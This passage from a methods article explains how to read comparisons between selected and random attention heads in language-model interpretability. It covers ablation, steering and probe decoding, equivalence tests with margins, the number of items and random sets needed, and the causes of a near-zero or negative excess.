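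The heads may still carry a usable instruction despite these failures. The full set of controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, with 25 prompts per task. The method can detect some transfers, since adding a known task vector to the residual stream raised success from 27% to 80% when the prompt left the task open. But the same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task, and the activations in the head tests also had to overcome an explicit instruction. The rest of the model still had access to the word "before" or "after", so one head's activations may have been too weak to override it.

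### Selected heads with a large ablation effect

Selected heads sometimes clearly matter more than random ones, as with two of the selections in Kadir and Sonntag's masking test. The broadest evidence comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which reports ablations in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The models had to learn a task from ten examples in the prompt, such as pairs of words and their opposites.

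Yin and Steinhardt compared two kinds of heads. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. Function-vector heads carry a summary of the task. To find the function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered.

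The function-vector heads were scored on 26 tasks and the ablations were tested on 19 others, which prevents the selection from inflating the result. Each ablation covered between 1% and 20% of the heads and replaced each head's output with its average. Ablating function-vector heads lowered accuracy far more than ablating the same number of random heads, especially in larger models.

Ablating induction heads also did more damage than ablating random heads, but many induction heads have fairly high function-vector scores. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2% of function-vector heads, ablating induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large loss. Induction heads had seemed important mostly because some of them also scored high as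 function-vector heads.

The remaining induction heads do matter on a different measure. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this advantage more than ablating function-vector heads did. An excess near zero on the example-based tasks would therefore not have shown that induction heads are useless.

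The random heads came from the whole model, while function-vector heads tend to be in the middle and later layers. Yin and Steinhardt also ablated random heads from one layer at a time, which tests whether particular layers are fragile. But this isn't a layer-matched control, because the selected heads are spread over several layers. When they needed to ablate more heads than a layer had, they ablated the whole layer and took the rest from other layers.

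Tan and colleagues found another large gap when they rebuilt a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B. They kept ordinary attention in a quarter of its heads, replaced it in the rest with a version that needs less compute, and retrained the model. The table shows how well the rebuilt model could find a single item in a long text.

| Heads that keep ordinary attention | Original text length (%) | Longer texts (%) |
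|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked in the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 |
| Random, from the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 |
| Highest-ranked within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 |
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 |

The excess is 39 points at the original length when the heads come from the whole model, even though the other heads could adapt during retraining. When every layer keeps the same number of heads, the excess is only 4 points, and it disappears on longer texts. Choosing the right number of heads for each layer may therefore account for much of the benefit. A random set with as many heads in each layer as the best selection would test this, but the study doesn't include one.

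Both studies chose heads by their effect on the model's output, not by how well a probe could decode a concept from them. They show that a small set of heads can affect the output far more than random heads do, but they do not show whether a probe would have found the same heads.

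## What an excess near zero does and does not show

An excess is the difference between two scores, so the meaning of an excess near zero depends on how high both scores are. Suppose guessing gives 50% accuracy, and probes tested on held-out statements average 81% on selected heads and 80% on random heads. Probes can then predict the label from random heads nearly as well as from selected ones. If the averages were 52% and 51%, the excess would still be one point, but the probes would barely beat guessing on either set.

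Both situations occur in published results. On one dataset, *HalluTracer* scored 88.3% with selected heads and 88.0% with random ones, so the label was readable almost everywhere. Kadir and Sonntag steered 20 selected heads in InternVL3.5-8B, another vision-language model, and got a score of 0.006, versus 0.003 for a random set. Neither set had much effect on the answers. Steering other heads in that model may still work, since a set chosen with a different question and attention source scored 0.075.

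For steering and ablation, the baseline is the unaltered model, and two high scores have a different meaning for each measure:

| Score | Both sets far from the baseline | Both sets close to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding | Most heads carry the label | The probe can't read the label from either set |
| Steering | Many heads can pass on the push, or the edit is strong enough to work anywhere | The edit fails in both sets |
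| Ablation | Removing almost any heads damages the task | The model can do without either set |

### A precise zero and an uncertain one

A statistically non-significant difference between selected and random heads does not show that the selected heads are no better, because the study may be too small to detect a real difference. Lakens (2017) warns against this inference in *Equivalence Tests*. He found 108 articles in one psychology journal that contained the words "no effect", and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant test.

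Data can show that an excess is too small to matter, though not that it is exactly zero. In an equivalence test, the researcher chooses the smallest excess that would matter, called the margin, before seeing the results. If the whole 90% confidence interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the researcher treats the excess as practically zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate. One tests whether the excess is above minus the margin, the other tests whether it is below plus the margin, and both must succeed.

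Suppose the measured excess is 0.4 points and the margin is 1.5. With a standard error of 0.3, the 90% interval is 0.4 ± 1.645 × 0.3, or −0.1 to 0.9. This lies inside the margin, so the result supports equivalence. With a standard error of 2.0, the interval is −2.9 to 3.7. The selected heads could be clearly better than random ones, clearly worse or about the same, so the result is inconclusive. Neither result differs significantly from zero, so an ordinary significance test would not distinguish them.

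An excess can also be real but too small to matter. If the standard error were 0.1, the 95% interval would be 0.2 to 0.6, which excludes zero but lies well inside the margin. The advantage of the selected heads in *HalluTracer* may be of this kind.

### How many items and random sets a test needs

Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, which implies that the standard error should be at most the margin divided by 2.93. A study then has an 80% chance of showing equivalence if the true excess is zero. For a margin of 1.5 points, the limit is 0.51 points. (If the true excess is 0.4, the chance falls to about two thirds.)

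Suppose the gap between the selected heads' score and the random average has a standard deviation of 30 points across items. Reaching a standard error of 0.51 points then requires about 3,400 items. With 300 items, the interval would extend 2.8 points either way, so even a measured excess of exactly zero could not support equivalence. Halving the equivalence margin quadruples the number of items needed.

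More items don't help if there are too few random sets. The standard error of the excess is roughly

$$\text{SE}(E) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{items}}^2}{n} + \frac{s_R^2}{B}}$$

where $s_{\text{items}}$ is the standard deviation across the *n* items and $s_R$ is the standard deviation across the *B* random sets. If the random sets vary by 5 points, 20 of them leave a standard error of at least 1.1 points, however many items there are.

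Kadir and Sonntag's results include both a precise excess near zero and an imprecise one. Their steering excess was 0.001, but the random sets varied so much that its 90% interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.1, so a considerable advantage is still possible. For one of the selections based on the last token, the masking excess was −0.002, with an interval of about −0.007 to 0.003, which rules out anything close to the 0.127 of their best selection.

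### Choosing the margin

When neither theory nor practice suggests a margin, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. For attention heads, this could make the test too easy to pass. A study with few items would get a wide margin, such as 6 points. Finding that selected heads are within 6 points of random ones isn't very informative if selection could plausibly gain only 5.

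A margin based on the size of the selected heads' effect is easier to defend. If steering the selected heads raises accuracy by 10 points, an excess within a margin of 1.5 points means that random heads achieve at least 85% of that gain. If the selected heads raise accuracy by only 1 point, the same margin is larger than the whole effect.

*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) advises against relying on standard benchmarks for small or large effects. In its example of a margin, a company testing a sales tactic treats any change below $10,000 in a branch's monthly sales as practically zero. For head selection, the margin could be the loss in accuracy that a user would accept to skip the selection step.

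Isager and Fitzgerald also test whether an effect is *larger* than the margin in either direction. This requires the whole 95% interval to lie beyond the margin. If the result passes neither this test nor the equivalence test, it is inconclusive. With a margin of 1.5 points, the verdicts are:

| Excess | Standard error | 90% interval | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 to 0.9 | −0.2 to 1.0 | Practically zero |
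| 0.4 | 2.0 | −2.9 to 3.7 | −3.5 to 4.3 | Inconclusive |
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 to 3.0 | 0.8 to 3.2 | Inconclusive |
| −3.0 | 0.5 | −3.8 to −2.2 | −4.0 to −2.0 | Meaningfully negative |

A measured excess of 2.0 with a standard error of 0.6 is significantly above zero and fails the equivalence test. The true excess may still be smaller than 1.5, so this result doesn't show that selection has a worthwhile benefit.

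### Finding the cause of a small excess

Even a precise zero may come from the way the researcher ran the test. Each common cause has its own check:

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Too few items | Compute the 90% interval | The interval extends past the margin, and more items narrow it |
| Saturated metric | Look at the absolute scores, then use log-probability | Accuracy is near its floor or ceiling, and a gap appears in log-probability |
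| Widely varying random sets | Plot the score of every random set | Scores range far above and below the selected set |
| Selected heads in the random pool | Redraw the random sets without them | The excess grows |
| Redundancy | Ablate larger sets together, with random sets of equal size | An excess appears only for the larger sets |
| Intervention too strong | Lower the strength for both sets | An excess appears at weaker settings |
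| Intervention too weak or misplaced | Raise the strength, improve the direction or change the token positions | An excess appears after the change |
| No specialisation | Make all the checks above, then test heads known to matter | The known heads show an excess, but the selected heads stay within the margin |

Accuracy can hide an effect completely, as in Huang's addition task, where GPT-2 small has no correct answers to lose.

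The choice of token positions matters just as much. Kadir and Sonntag blocked 100 selected heads from attending to the image only while the model processed the question and answer options, which gave a masking score of 0.140. Blocking the same heads only at the last token of the prompt gave a score of 0.000. A study that tested only the last token would have found no excess for heads that the model needs at other positions.

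The last check in the table is a positive control, which tests whether the method can detect heads that do matter. Kadir and Sonntag needed one when they compared pairs of selections that shared most of their heads. In three pairs, masking the 71 to 91 shared heads had a measurable effect, but masking the 9 to 29 heads in only one selection did not. Masking random subsets of the shared heads, cut to the same small sizes, had no measurable effect either. The test couldn't detect an effect in groups that small, so it provides little evidence about whether the unshared heads matter.

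Heads with opposite effects can also cancel out. If ablating each of two selected heads lowers a score by 0.4 and ablating each of two others raises it by 0.4, the average effect of the four is zero. Scoring each head separately would reveal this.

### Four combinations of decoding and causal excess

A set of heads can have a decoding excess, a causal excess (in steering or ablation), both or neither. The table gives the strongest claim each combination supports. In the table, "no" means that the excess is practically zero rather than merely uncertain.

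| Decoding excess | Causal excess | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The label is easier to read from these heads than from ordinary ones, and intervening on them affects behaviour more |
| Yes | No | These heads are a better place to read the label |
| No | Yes | Intervening on these heads affects behaviour more, but a probe reads the label no better from them |
| No | No | On these measures, the selected heads are no better than ordinary ones |

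Even when both excesses are positive, later layers may be using something the heads carry other than what the probe reads. Huang ranks claims about heads from weakest to strongest as correlation, decodability, intervention effect, specific causal contribution and mechanistic role. Two positive excesses support a claim of an intervention effect. To support a claim of specific causal contribution, a study also needs to show that the effect is specific to the target task, and the effects of Huang's heads in GPT-2 small were not reliably specific. A claim of mechanistic role requires further evidence, for example from copying activations between prompts.

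Heads with only a decoding excess may be useful for a detector. The probe-selected heads in Wang and Veitch's study are probably an example, since they had high probe accuracy but no advantage in written answers after an edit was trained for each set of heads. Wang and Veitch caution that such heads don't provide a way to monitor behaviour, because edits in unrelated places can change what the model writes. A probe on the selected heads could miss such a change.

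Selected heads can also show a causal excess without a decoding excess. If most heads carry the label, an important head may differ from the others in where it sends the information or in how strongly later layers respond to it. The heads that Quirke selected by ablation fit this pattern.

When neither excess is present, the absolute scores show whether the concept is readable everywhere or hardly anywhere the researcher looked. The result also applies only to the model as it was when tested. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) tracked heads that help small models work out the meaning of ambiguous words, ablating them at many points in training. In Pythia-14M, the damage remained clear throughout training in the layer that contained the heads. Ablating the corresponding heads in the larger Pythia-410M also hurt performance, but the paper describes the effect at the end of training as indistinguishable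 from that of ablating comparison heads. This does not show that the two effects are equivalent. The larger model may have developed other ways to do the same job.

Steering and ablation results need separate entries if they disagree. An excess only in ablation suggests that the model relies on the selected heads more than on others, although the tested steering intervention works no better on them. An excess only in steering suggests that the selected heads are a good place to change behaviour, even if the model doesn't normally depend on them.

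### When selected heads do worse than random heads

A clearly negative excess, unlike a small one, may mean that the selected heads work against the behaviour. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) measured how often a model relied on names as a shortcut in problems with swapped names, and ranked heads by how much ablating them weakened this reliance. The model used the shortcut 73.6% of the time with ten random heads ablated, and 82.5% of the time (95% interval 75.9% to 87.6%) with the ten lowest-ranked heads ablated.

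If the score is the fall in shortcut use, the excess for those ten heads is −8.9 points. They affect shortcut use more than random heads do, but in the opposite direction, because they normally suppress the shortcut. A one-sided test for a positive excess would group them with heads that have no special effect.

In steering, a negative excess can mean that the push is in the wrong direction, as it was for two of Kadir and Sonntag's selections. Reversing the push for the selected heads might make them useful, but only a new test could confirm this.

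In decoding, a negative excess means that the label is harder to read from the selected heads than from random heads. This can happen when a study selects heads for some other property, such as attention or the damage caused by ablating them. If the study used probes to select the heads, a clearly negative excess on held-out data suggests an error in the analysis or a difference between the selection data and the held-out data.

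### What a near-zero excess doesn't rule out

The model may represent the concept even if the excess is near zero. If probes decode the concept well from both the selected and the random heads, the result is evidence that the concept is spread across many heads. If they decode it poorly from both, the information may be in the MLP layers, at other token positions or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Comparing two sets of heads doesn't test any of these possibilities.

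The selected heads may also have a large effect even when the excess is near zero. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, steering the probe-selected heads raised Gemma-7B's accuracy on the family-relationship task by 24.6 points, though steering random heads raised it slightly more. In ablation, removing a selected head may do little harm because other heads can replace its contribution. Huang cites earlier work in which researchers removed many heads with little loss of performance, and notes that a removable head may still have been doing something specific to the task.

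A near-zero excess also does not show that a method using the selected heads fails. The *HalluTracer* detector picks the best head in each layer, which gained at most 0.7 points over choosing at random. The detector still had the highest AUROC of the compared methods in 23 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark. Much of its performance comes from averaging over layers. In all 18 comparisons, the average beat the single layer that performed best in training, by 0.55 to 5.15 points.

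### What a near-zero excess undercuts

A precisely measured excess near zero weakens the claim that the selected heads in particular carry the concept. If random heads decode truthfulness equally well, "truthfulness heads" is a misleading name for the selected ones, because it would also fit many others. If the excess is near zero only for steering, the name may still be reasonable on other grounds, but successful steering is no longer evidence for it.

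How far a result near zero weakens the claim that a concept is localised in some heads depends on what "localised" means. Wang and Veitch describe a range of meanings. The weakest is that editing those heads can change the behaviour, which any successful edit shows by definition. The strongest is that the concept resides only in those heads, or at least that the heads are necessary to the model. They argue that monitoring truthfulness through a small set of heads requires this strongest meaning. There may be useful meanings in between, but they see none under which a concept would count as localised in heads that are no better than random ones.

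An excess near zero also means that probe selection doesn't explain the method's success. A paper might train 1,024 probes, keep 16 heads and steer them successfully. If steering 16 random heads works as well, the success comes from the edit, the number of heads or some other part of the method, although readers will naturally credit the probes. When the random heads come from the same layers as the selected ones, choosing those layers may still have helped.

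Selection can still be worthwhile for reasons the main score doesn't capture. In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, for example, the main benefit of selecting heads over editing every head was fewer repetitive answers. Someone who drops the selection step because the excess is near zero should therefore compare side effects too.
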